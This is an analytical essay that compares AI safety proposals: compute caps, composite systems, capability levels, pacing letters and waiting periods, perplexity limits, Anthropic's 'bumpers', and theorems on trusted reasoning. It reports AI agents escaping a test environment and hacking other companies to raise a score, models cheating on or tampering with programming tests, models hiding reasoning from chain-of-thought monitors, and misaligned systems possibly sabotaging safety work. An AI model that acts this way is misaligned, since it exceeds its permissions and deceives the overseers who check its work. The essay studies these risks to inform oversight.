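In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, reads the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence. He proposes that people not build systems that have all three at or above the level of the most capable people. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and AlphaGo is extremely capable, but only at a single game. Systems with two of the properties would be legal but would need careful management.

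To enforce this, Aguirre wants governments to cap the computation used to train and run AI systems. He thinks they could because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Developers would also face strict liability for harm from systems that combine the three properties. Many useful systems would fall well below the caps. The protein-folding program AlphaFold, for example, needed about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

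In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the online edition of *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre explains that generality could come from combining tools. Ordinary software and AI components would work together in ways that people can monitor and understand. Some components might be black boxes, but none would be close to AGI on its own. When the combined system acts by itself, he wants guarantees that limit what it can do. He defines a guarantee as a probability together with a reason to believe it.

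Autonomy is probably the hardest of the three properties to keep out. A short program can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent by carrying out the actions the model suggests and reporting the results back to it. Aguirre acknowledges this difficulty in a footnote and mentions two possible remedies: training systems that plan poorly, or building ones that avoid questions about how to act.

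### Planning a chemical synthesis

A composite system could help a chemist plan how to make 100 grams of the painkiller paracetamol. A neural network trained on published reactions works backwards from the finished molecule and proposes routes to it. A short program discards any reaction in which the atoms on the two sides don't match. A second network predicts the *yield* of each step, the share of the theoretical maximum that the chemist will obtain. Another short program ranks the routes by cost per gram, and a last one writes the instructions. No part of the system orders or mixes chemicals until the chemist approves the instructions.

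One route starts from 4-nitrophenol, turns it into 4-aminophenol and then attaches an acetyl group. If the predicted yields are 90 and 80 per cent, the overall yield is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent. A hundred grams of paracetamol is about 0.66 moles, so the chemist needs 0.66 ÷ 0.72, or about 0.92 moles, of 4-nitrophenol. That comes to 128 grams. She can inspect the plan at each joint between the components:

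| Component | What it passes on | What the chemist can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Route network | A list of reactions for each route | Whether published examples support each reaction |
| Atom counter | The routes that balance | The count for any reaction |
| Yield network | A percentage for each step | How close its past predictions came to measured yields |
| Ranking program | Routes in order of cost | The formula and every number in it |
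| Instruction writer | Quantities and a procedure | The arithmetic, the hazards and the list of chemicals |

The chemist does not know why the route network suggested 4-nitrophenol, but she can still judge the suggestion, just as a proof checker can verify a proof without knowing how someone found it. In 2018 Marwin Segler and colleagues built a program of this kind, which combined neural networks with a search procedure to plan syntheses. In a blind comparison, chemists showed no clear preference between the program's routes and published ones.

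This planner lets people step in at all three of the times Leahy and Alfour distinguish. The chemist can read the ranking formula before she runs it, halt the planner when a yield looks implausible, and go back through the record if a batch fails. The components might work better together if they exchanged long lists of numbers instead of reactions and percentages, but then she could no longer understand what passes between them. *Keep The Future Human* puts human understanding ahead of performance in such cases.

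Even a person with perfect access to the connections between the parts sees only the routes that the network proposed. If it never suggests a safer route, she can't learn from the record that one exists.

Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, objects to leaving such networks inside the system at all. He argues that systems combining neural networks with symbolic programs still treat the networks as black boxes, so people can follow the program but not the networks. He thinks it is reasonable to expect each level of organisation to be somewhat comprehensible, even if nobody could understand the whole at once. He also objects on practical grounds, because engineers cannot easily take a trained network apart, change one piece or insert knowledge they already have. For example, a robot's developers may have an accurate map of a building but still have to let the robot learn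 the layout by moving around.

In the synthesis planner, Erden's demand would mean that the chemist could inspect the route network, find a learnt bias towards one kind of reaction, and correct it instead of only rejecting the routes that result from it.

### Understood parts in combination

All these proposals except the hardware caps depend on people being able to control a system by understanding or limiting its parts. The synthesis planner shows how this can fail even if every component works as described.

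Suppose the chemist asks for a more complicated molecule and the network proposes a thousand routes, each of which would really yield 60 per cent. The yield network's errors average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so its prediction for a route picked at random is right on average. But if the ranking program puts the highest predicted yield first, the top route is the one whose yield is most overestimated. The largest of a thousand such errors is typically about 32 points, so the planner predicts about 92 per cent for a route that would yield 60.

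A statistician would expect this result. A chemist who had tested the yield network and the ranking program separately would have found nothing wrong with either. She can protect herself by testing the chosen route on a small scale, or by getting a prediction from a second network whose errors are unrelated to the first's.

Parts can also push each other to extremes. In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used simple programs to price a biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*. One set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Either rule is harmless if the other price stays fixed, but together they multiplied the prices by about 1.27 in every round, until the book was priced at more than 23 million dollars.

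The simple parts did not prevent the failure, but they made its cause easy to find. Michael Eisen, the biologist who noticed the prices, worked out both rules after watching the prices for a few days. If two large neural networks had set the prices, he might have seen only that they were absurd.

Finding the cause gets harder as the number of parts grows. Leahy and Alfour give the example of Voyager, a system that plays the computer game Minecraft by having GPT-4 write short programs called skills, which later skills can reuse. Anyone who knows JavaScript can read them. Some are sensible building blocks, such as one that crafts a chest, but the collection soon includes overly specific skills, such as one for catching five fish safely and a second version of one for mining five pieces of coal. Leahy and Alfour want to prevent this with better programming languages, measures of complexity and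 human review, and they call it the key problem of their third phase.

When Conjecture's proposal, *Cognitive Emulation*, appeared on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that having many components does not by itself make a system interpretable, robust or ethical. Designers would have to demonstrate each property for the particular arrangement they chose. The objection seems right, and it applies equally to Aguirre's guarantees. If five components each work 99 per cent of the time and fail independently, all five work about 95 per cent of the time. But the ranking program makes the yield network's failures more likely to matter, so a reliability figure measured on the network alone would be misleading.

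Drexler accepts that services could combine in harmful ways. He expects the result to differ from the classic danger of a single scheming agent, and he writes that the conditions for keeping the whole system from acting like an agent need further study. Meanwhile, he would have competing services check one another, arguing that collusion between them is fragile and easy to disrupt. But the two pricing programs did not need to collude, because each was only reacting to the price the other had published.

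Designers of a composite system therefore still have to foresee how its parts will interact, and this requirement was the most plausible part of the argument from foresight. But the system gives them places to measure and intervene, which makes the interactions easier to study.

### Competition from opaque systems

Conjecture admitted that its proposal, cognitive emulation, was a slower path to AGI than training systems whose workings people do not understand, which it called Magic. It compared the two approaches to Deep Blue and AlphaZero respectively. AlphaZero, which learnt chess by playing against itself, was much stronger than Deep Blue and in some sense simpler. A sceptical reader on LessWrong thought cognitive emulation resembled AI research before deep learning, which had not worked until researchers switched to Magic.

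*A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* (CoEm is short for "cognitive emulation") warns that if the approach succeeded, the mere existence of a capable new architecture would motivate others to reproduce it, possibly without its safety properties. A rival could, for example, replace a slow, readable reasoning step with a fast network and leave out the record of where the Magic is.

Drexler argues that bounded services can compete with general agents, because customers want tasks done and developers do best by combining components that each focus on one task. He concludes that a general agent offers no compelling extra value. Developments since 2019 have weakened his claim about what works best for developers. Leading companies have trained single networks that translate, write programs and plan, and then connected these networks to tools. People often use the result as a set of services,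 but one opaque model provides many of them.

Keep The Future Human proposes a cap on computation. Modular systems might take more engineering effort than one huge network trained with massive computation, so a cap would make the more transparent approach also the more practical one. Leahy and Alfour also assume that society chooses not to go straight for superintelligence. Both proposals rely on a political decision to deal with competition, so transparent systems do not have to win on performance alone.

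A fixed cap would also become less effective over time. If Patel and Han's estimates for data and training recipes can be multiplied together, developers in 2025 needed about 1/44 as much computation as in 2019 to reach the same performance. Opaque models under the cap would keep improving, so regulators would have to keep lowering it, or component-based systems would have to improve just as quickly. Researchers can measure how much worse a readable model performs, but even a small gap matters to a company whose customers can switch to a rival.

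### Many human-level copies

If Conjecture had built an emulation that reasoned exactly as well as a good chemist, ten thousand copies running at fifty times her speed could have done 500,000 years of her work in a year. Readers on LessWrong raised this possibility in 2023. They also pointed out that nobody knows the upper limit of human ability, and one noted that people were poor at arithmetic until they invented a better way to write numbers.

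Another reader replied that emulations would be easier to control than people. Their owners could inspect and edit them, restore them to an earlier state, or run them through a test thousands of times. This would help people control each copy, but it doesn't address how much all the copies could do together.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy address the problem in part. They borrow Bostrom's distinction between minds that are superhuman because they are fast, because they consist of many smaller minds, or because they think better. Their limit on operations is meant for the first kind, but it would be very loose if set at the brain's estimated maximum. A language model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion operations to produce one token. At ten tokens a second, which is faster than most people talk, it needs 2 × 10¹² operations a second. A machine limited to 10¹⁷ operations a second could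 in principle run 50,000 such models at once.

Aguirre wants the cap on running AI systems partly to stop them from operating too quickly. Regulators can count chips more easily than they can measure intelligence, so a limit on speed and numbers is probably easier to enforce than one on how well a system thinks. But the limit would have to cover all the copies that work together, because an owner could get around a limit on each machine by buying more machines.

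Speed also affects whether people can follow the parts. If the chemist needs ten minutes to check a plan, she can check 48 in an eight-hour day. A planner that produces 10,000 plans a day would need more than two hundred chemists to check them all. With fewer chemists and no other help, it could run only as fast as they could check its plans. Drexler expects AI systems to help with criticism and monitoring, which would reduce the load, but the chemists would then rely on another machine to check most of the plans.

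## Proposals to rise by capability levels and stop at each

When a new language model arrives before anyone has finished studying the last one, developers must either slow down or trust systems that haven't been fully studied. Several proposals would keep today's opaque trained networks but control how fast they become more capable. Developers would stop at each *capability level*, a stage of general ability, to study the system and add safeguards before going on. Proponents disagree about how to tell where a level ends and, less openly, about whether anyone has to understand a system before building the next one or whether testing it is enough.

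### Where one level ends and the next begins

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated AI systems by comparing them with people. A Level 1 system is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. Levels 2, 3 and 4 begin at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a Level 5 system outperforms everyone. If a thousand professional translators sit an exam and a program scores higher than 930 of them, the program is at Level 3 for translation. To count as Level 3 AGI, it would have to do as well across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues rated the protein-folding program AlphaFold at Level 5 for its one task, but ChatGPT only at Level 1 as a general system.

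*Four Phases of AGI* has fewer and broader stages, and the last boundary depends on power rather than skill:

| Phase | What its systems can do | In a conflict with humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Below human | Many tasks, but on average less well than people | People win |
| Human-level | A wide range of the valuable work people do | People probably win |
| Moderately superhuman | Feats that no known person could manage | Either side could win |
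| Superintelligent | Feats that people may not be able to imagine | The AI wins |

An exam can show whether a program has reached the 93rd percentile, but not whether it could defeat humanity, because that depends on computer security, how many copies are running and how people respond. There might be no clear proof that a program could defeat humanity until one did.

*Four Phases of AGI* proposes staying below "g(doom)", the level of general capability at which releasing a system with the wrong goals would be disastrous. Meanwhile, developers would use the systems they have and invest in safety techniques that raise this level. People would have to know roughly where this level is before they reach it, which means predicting the behaviour of systems that nobody has built. The post lists such prediction as an unsolved problem, along with measuring intelligence beyond the human range.

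Human-level AI may be well short of dangerous, because a system that can outdo one person might still be far from outdoing all of society. Large companies and governments employ between hundreds of thousands and tens of millions of people. But many AI systems could also work together. A single machine as fast as Trazzi and Yampolskiy's upper estimate for the brain could run 50,000 language models at once, so human-level systems could close much of the gap through numbers alone.

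The phases are also blurry, and one system can be in several at once. By late 2026, language models had proved theorems that no person had managed to prove, but Naam found that the tasks they completed in ordinary office work were much shorter than those they completed on benchmarks. A developer who has promised to stop at the human level could probably find a test on which her model has not yet reached that level.

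### Assuming that capability rises in small steps

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, covers systems up to Level 4 and leaves superintelligence for later. One of its assumptions is that there is *no human ceiling*, meaning no fundamental obstacle that would hold AI at the human level, so developers can't count on progress stopping there on its own. People also become worse at supervising a system as its abilities move further beyond theirs, so the plan relies partly on other AI systems for oversight.

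Another assumption is *approximate continuity*, which means that general capability will not make large jumps if the inputs to AI development, such as computing power and research effort, increase fairly gradually. Developers can then test their safeguards on each model and correct them for the next. The safeguards have to work only for the next few steps, not for every possible machine. Shah and colleagues think that if a single step led from chatbots to a system that could do all the work in the economy, developers would very likely overlook some major problem.

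Progress can be continuous and still fast. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI will automate research and that the inputs will then grow faster and faster. A step that once took a year might take a month and still be small. The sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's loss in 2026 therefore doesn't refute the assumption of continuity, because it is a change per year and followed years of investment.

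Smooth overall progress can still bring sudden changes in what a model can do. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes about 1 per cent of such proofs. At 95 per cent per step it completes 36 per cent, and at 99 per cent it completes 82 per cent. Someone who measured only finished proofs would see almost no progress and then a sudden jump. OpenAI's mathematical results arrived much like this, one after another, once the company had upgraded its model. To benefit from smooth progress, developers have to measure the abilities that improve gradually, and they may not know which of these lead to a dangerous ability.

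DeepMind's plan does not require anyone to understand a model's mechanism before development continues. To address deliberate misuse, developers first test whether the model can cause severe harm. If it can, they add safeguards, and a separate team that knows how the safeguards work tries to break them. To guard against a model with goals of its own, developers treat it like an employee the company cannot fully trust. A bank that requires a second signature on every large transfer doesn't need to know what a clerk is thinking. Interpretability could strengthen these measures, but they do not depend on it.

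### The pacing letter and Amodei's two essays

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

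A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back work with other countries on the technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace" the most advanced automated AI development (quoted in Willison, 2026). By one count on the first evening, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff and about 3 per cent of OpenAI's had signed. By early August, the letter had 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

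In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi stresses that the letter was about preparing the option to slow down, not slowing down now. The letter set no level at which to stop, but every proposal to rise by levels needs the option to slow down, because a company that would lose too much by stopping, or can't tell whether its rivals have stopped, probably won't stop at any level.

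In September Amodei went further and called for the slowdown itself. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him describing current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted to spend part of that time on interpretability, but he did not make understanding the mechanism a condition for continuing.

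His second essay, on 30 November, outlined a US law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the law would require companies to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, meet safety thresholds and give independent evaluators "employee-like access". The government could block models it judged unsafe. The law might also require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop a more advanced successor.

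Anthropic already has a weaker rule of this kind. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models, although safety work is exempt. It has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

### What a wait of 60 to 90 days achieves

METR estimates that time horizons double every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(60/110), or about 1.5, in 60 days and by about 1.8 in 90 days. If one company made no progress for 60 to 90 days while the rest of the field kept to the trend, the best horizon elsewhere would rise from 27 hours to roughly 39 to 48 hours. Over Anthropic's 14 days, it would grow by about 9 per cent.

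But the company's research would continue during the wait, because its researchers could still use the previous model. Suppose the old model makes them twice as fast as they would be without AI, and the new one three times as fast. In a 75-day wait, they do work that would take 150 days without AI, instead of the 225 days' worth they would have done with the new model. Making up the missing 75 days' worth takes 25 days at the new speed, so the wait delays the next model by 25 days rather than 75. If the new model made them ten times as fast, the same wait would delay the next model by 60 days.

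Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. The comparison fits because the wait has little effect while new models add little to research, and more effect as they add more. If only the newest model could build the next one, a 60-day wait would limit the field to about six generations of models a year, however fast the machines worked.

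For now, the delay would probably be modest. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. Because part of their speed comes from this learning, they would slow down somewhat if the Americans did, so the factor of 1.5 to 1.8 is closer to an upper limit on what they would gain from one wait. ChinaTalk distinguishes slowing development from holding finished models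 back from the public, which does not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies.

The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next. But nobody is required to understand the model by the ninetieth day, and some faults take about that long to notice. Anthropic took two months to discover the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified agency could extend the wait, but its officials would need a standard for deciding when people had learnt enough, and that standard would have to come from the law's safety thresholds.

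### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different plan a few hours after Amodei's second essay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Even a perfectly aligned AI could be a problem, they write, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." Their proposal turns something like the argument from foresight into a rule. They assume that developers can build machines they can't understand, and want developers to agree not to go too far.

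The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards to pass each threshold. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would concentrate on *monitorability*, or how well people can detect what a model is doing. In the post that published OpenAI's loss figures, Pachocki had suggested a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors as a possible milestone. Today's monitors read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and raise an alarm if, for example, the model plans to alter a test instead of passing it.

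The method already faces two problems. IT之家 reports that Kaplan, in his reply to Pachocki, conceded that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.1 is also better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked. Kaplan still expects monitors to catch particular kinds of misbehaviour, such as escaping from a test environment, if developers make the monitors more capable as the models grow.

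Pachocki wrote that developers should keep to the limit until they are better able to "understand and monitor" AI behaviour. A monitor provides only part of that. It can catch a model altering a test even if nobody can predict when the model will try, just as a bank can spot a stolen card from an odd series of purchases without knowing how the thief got it. Altman and Brockman's first threshold therefore requires somewhat less than understanding the behaviour and much less than understanding the mechanism. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* notes that Pachocki did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

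### The dispute over perplexity

Altman and Brockman would base the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations. They call perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ. Pachocki's main argument for using perplexity is that new abilities keep emerging as prediction improves. A limit on perplexity would stop a model even if it had a new ability that nobody had thought to test for, which a limit based on tests for known dangers would miss. The limit could matter soon. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.70, and at the 2026 rate of improvement, the loss would fall from 0.76 to that level in less than five months.

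However, human-level perplexity is not a useful reference point for measuring how far AI exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3, so AI was already superhuman by this measure before ChatGPT existed.

Comparing the losses of different companies' models is also difficult, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's tokens average four characters and its model has a loss of 0.80 per token, or 0.20 per character. A rival's tokens average five characters and its model has a loss of 0.90 per token, or 0.18 per character. The rival's model predicts the same text better, even though its loss per token is higher. Companies could correct for this by reporting the loss per character on a shared set of texts, but they also train on different data, which affects how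 well each model predicts any particular set.

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same pretraining loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on his index of general capability. With a limit at 0.89, a regulator would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to seek a high score rather than do the task as intended. For instance, if the reward for a programming task depends only on passing the tests, a model may learn to tamper with them.

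Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, and point out that a model could surely be extremely capable without ever using the letter "Z". Suppose one token in a hundred contains that letter, and a developer trains a model to give each of these tokens a probability so low that its loss on them is 20. If the model's average loss on all other tokens is 0.70, its overall average is about 0.89, which would make it look only slightly better than GPT-4. An auditor who could examine the model would notice this trick, but probably not every subtler one.

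Pachocki acknowledged that the unknown minimum of the loss causes another difficulty. He expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach that minimum. Thresholds spaced evenly in loss would then be increasingly far apart in ability, and a step that was safe at a loss of 0.80 might be far too large at 0.65.

Developers would also keep working while they waited at a threshold. Lorica, summarising Anthropic's reply, notes that they could use the time to find better ways to train. Something similar may have happened by accident before the acceleration of 2026, if gw is right that OpenAI was catching up on delayed work. The next model after a long stop could thus be a much bigger step than it would have been without one. Regulators would have to control the size of each step as well as the time between steps.

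Larsen and colleagues conclude that a simple perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of pacing AI, and that it could be part of a better scheme. Kaplan wants evasion tests, resident auditors, benchmarks of the finished model rather than the pretrained one, records of how much AI speeds up research, and a delay before a new model helps develop its successor.

This combination would make it harder for companies to pass by improving a single number. But all five are tests, records or delays, and a company could satisfy them all without understanding why its model behaves as it does.

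### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics think the companies are proposing limits for their own benefit. *Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made this charge against Amodei's second essay. Freedom Bunker reports that he argued that rules for frontier developers with armies of lawyers would let the established companies write the rules and shut others out. He also objected that Amodei said nothing about how to control the officials who could block a model.

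The charge fits the risk assessments and resident evaluators better than it fits the waiting period. Assessments and evaluators cost a newcomer nearly as much as a large company, so they favour companies that already have money. The waiting period applies to whichever company has just advanced the frontier, and it gives the others time to catch up. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

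Verification is a more serious weakness, at least while the rules remain voluntary. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic knew the original date for the delayed training run or would see the run begin. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day rule. Tech Trenches accepts that something did change, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

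Resident evaluators are supposed to solve this problem, but thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have so far not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to get around the requirement.

Representative Greg Casar, who has introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, objects that the plan is too weak. He argues that slowing down is not enough if AI becomes too powerful for people to control. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. He believes that developers can build AI safely and promises that Anthropic will stop if it comes to think otherwise. thezvi replies that Amodei does not explain why he believes this, or how he would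 find out that he was wrong.

### Bumpers instead of understanding

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) covers what to do if neither laws nor understanding arrive in time. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at the company, writes in it that people are unlikely to understand alignment well enough before the first human-level systems appear, and even less likely to know that they do. The work would be closer to today's machine learning than to aerospace engineering, and engineers would have little confidence in what they were doing. He proposes relying on trial and error and building many ways to catch the errors, like the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter.

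Developers start with a pretrained model and train it to be helpful and honest. At several points they examine it, for example by looking for signs of hidden goals in its internal parts and by putting it in situations that tempt it to misbehave. If they find a warning sign, they look for the likely cause, go back to an earlier version, change the training and try again. For example, when Anthropic tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, it noticed that the model was cheating on programming tasks and reduced the cheating by adjusting the training. Developers continue to monitor the model after release.

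No single check has to be reliable. If six checks each miss 30 per cent of misaligned models and their failures are unrelated, fewer than one in a thousand of those models will get past all six. But if a model can recognise all six as tests, they may fail together. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports, however, that models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. So a model that notices a test does not always behave better in it. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use.

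Bowman worries more about repeating the process too often. Suppose the checks catch 99 out of 100 misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, only about 1 per cent of the models that pass are misaligned. If only one attempt in 100 produces an aligned model, about half of the models that pass are misaligned. A developer whose first fifty attempts have failed has good reason to think she is in the second situation. Bowman estimates that developers with excellent and varied checks could perhaps repeat the process thousands of times, but that with only two or three checks, a handful of attempts could be too many.

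Of these proposals, Bowman's is the most explicit that tests have to take the place of understanding. It still relies on some understanding, since developers have to guess the cause of a warning sign to avoid merely hiding it. He also limits how far the method can go, because once systems are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety, they may get past the checks in ways no human tester would have thought of. Bowman hopes that by then human-level systems will be doing much of the safety research. If those systems are misaligned, they could sabotage the work meant to make their successors safe.

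## What theorems prove about trusted machines and comprehensible software

Bowman's hope that human-level systems will do much of the safety research depends on whether people can rely on what those systems report. The ideal assistant would never make a false claim about the next system, even if it often had to answer that it didn't know. Several mathematical results limit what such an assistant could do, and others limit how well anyone can understand or predict a program. In these theorems, words such as "trusted" and "comprehensible" have much stricter meanings than in everyday use.

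### Programs that may never stop

Most of these results go back to the *halting problem*, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Some cases are easy, such as a program that only counts upwards and so never stops. Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a much harder one. A program of fewer than two dozen lines can search through all positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, and stop only if it finds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The program never stops, but proving this means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

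Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program, H, always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a second program that runs H on the second program's own text. This program loops forever if H outputs that it will stop, and stops if H outputs that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

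The proof allows for programs that solve many cases and give no answer in the rest. Charlesworth mentions one from 2006, by a team that Microsoft Research coordinated. It proved that some practical operating-system programs halt.

### A checker that never errs

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, consider AI systems that may decline to answer, and define three properties:

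- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know" as often as it likes. If it uses random numbers, every answer it has any chance of giving must be correct.
- People *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate. They may base the assumption on a proof, on tests or on both, and they may be mistaken.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it can solve every problem for which some person has a provably correct solution. A system that uses random numbers needs only some chance of solving each one.

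They prove that an accurate and trusted system cannot have human-level reasoning.

In the main version of the proof, the system's task is to decide whether programs are *well-behaved*, which means that they stop on every input. Call the system A. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that they name after the logician Kurt Gödel, here G for short. Its input is the text of some program P, together with a step-by-step record of A at work on P. G then does the following:

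1. It checks that A could really take every step in the record when examining P. If not, G stops.
2. It checks whether the record ends with the verdict that P is well-behaved. If not, G stops.
3. Otherwise, it runs P with this same text and record as the input, and then outputs something different from P's output.

If A is accurate, G always stops. The record is finite, so the checks take a finite time. Only the third step could go on for ever, because it runs P. But G reaches that step only if A has classified P as well-behaved. If A is accurate, that classification is correct, so P stops.

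But A can never declare G itself well-behaved. Suppose it did, and someone gave G its own text and the record of A's work. The record would pass both checks, so G would run G on the same input to output something different from the result. G's output can't differ from itself, so G would never produce one. It would start a copy of itself, which would start another, and so on without end. G would therefore not be well-behaved, and A's claim would be false.

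An accurate A therefore cannot settle the question, but a person who trusts A can. From the assumption that A is accurate, she can prove by the short argument above that G always stops. A cannot use the same argument, even if its programmers program it to assume its own accuracy, because its verdict that G always stops would make G run for ever on some input. Her proof depends on A being accurate, since G may also run for ever on some input if A sometimes makes false claims.

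The person in Panigrahy and Sharan's proof has an advantage over A because G is built around A and not around her. Another AI system that assumed A's accuracy could solve the problem in the same way, but it would fail on a similar program built around itself. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people are superior to machines in general. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, by contrast, had earlier argued that Gödel's work shows human minds can do more than any machine. Critics answered that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound.

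### How little the machine has to miss

A system fails this definition of human-level reasoning if it misses a single problem that somebody can solve, so G alone would disqualify A even if A could solve every other problem that any mathematician has ever solved. By the same standard, probably no individual mathematician reasons at the human level, since others have solved problems that she cannot. A system that misses G could still do very well on Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, which measure overall performance.

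Engineers could retrain A to recognise G, but Panigrahy and Sharan point out that someone could then construct a new G for the retrained system. They accept that a system with such a gap might still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also suggest, more speculatively, that programs which call the system judging them may become less far-fetched as AI systems become more general. This seems right, since a company could easily have a language model review code that sends requests to the same model. But programmers write such code to use the model's answers, whereas G is a problem for A only because it contradicts A's answers.

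The same method works for harm. Suppose A checks whether programs are harmless, always finishes, and does no harm while it runs. Now take a program that runs A on its own text, does something harmful if A returns "harmless", and otherwise does nothing. An accurate A cannot return "harmless" for this program, so the program never does any harm. A person who trusts A can work this out, but A cannot certify the program. For a designer, this is the better way to fail, because A rejects a harmless program but still approves no harmful ones.

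A can also miss an answer because it is too slow. In another construction, a program runs A to find out whether the program itself will stop within a trillion steps. If A answers "no", the program stops at once, and otherwise it runs for ever. Suppose that everything apart from running A takes a hundred steps. If A answered "no" after a billion steps, the program would stop a hundred steps later, well within the limit, and A would be wrong. An accurate A can therefore answer "no" only after nearly a trillion steps, too late for the program to stop in time. A person who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program will not stop within the limit.

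Panigrahy and Sharan turn this into a result about searching for a path through a network in which each state of the program is a point. An accurate system may need almost as many steps as the network has points, although a short proof shows that no path exists. They have a similar result for planning, where the program's states are like positions in a puzzle and its steps are like moves.

### Forecasts in place of certain answers

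Requiring that a system never be wrong may be too strict, so Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a system that, when given a program, answers "halts" with some probability p. The program may use random numbers too, so whether it halts can depend on chance. They call the system *calibrated* if, for every program on which it ever answers "halts", the true probability of halting is within 0.25 of p. They require the same for "does not halt".

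The troublesome program now runs A on the program's own text repeatedly to test whether A answers "halts" more or less than half the time. The program loops forever if the result is more than half and stops if it is less. If A answers "halts" exactly half the time, the test usually never reaches a result, so the program keeps running.

| How often A answers "halts" | How often the program halts | What calibration would require |
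|---|---|---|
| More than half the time | At most 1% | More than 25% |
| Exactly half the time | At most 10% | Between 25% and 75% |
| Less than half the time, but sometimes | At least 99% | Less than 75% |
| Never | At least 99% | Nothing |

A can stay calibrated only if it never answers "halts", although the program halts at least 99 times in 100.

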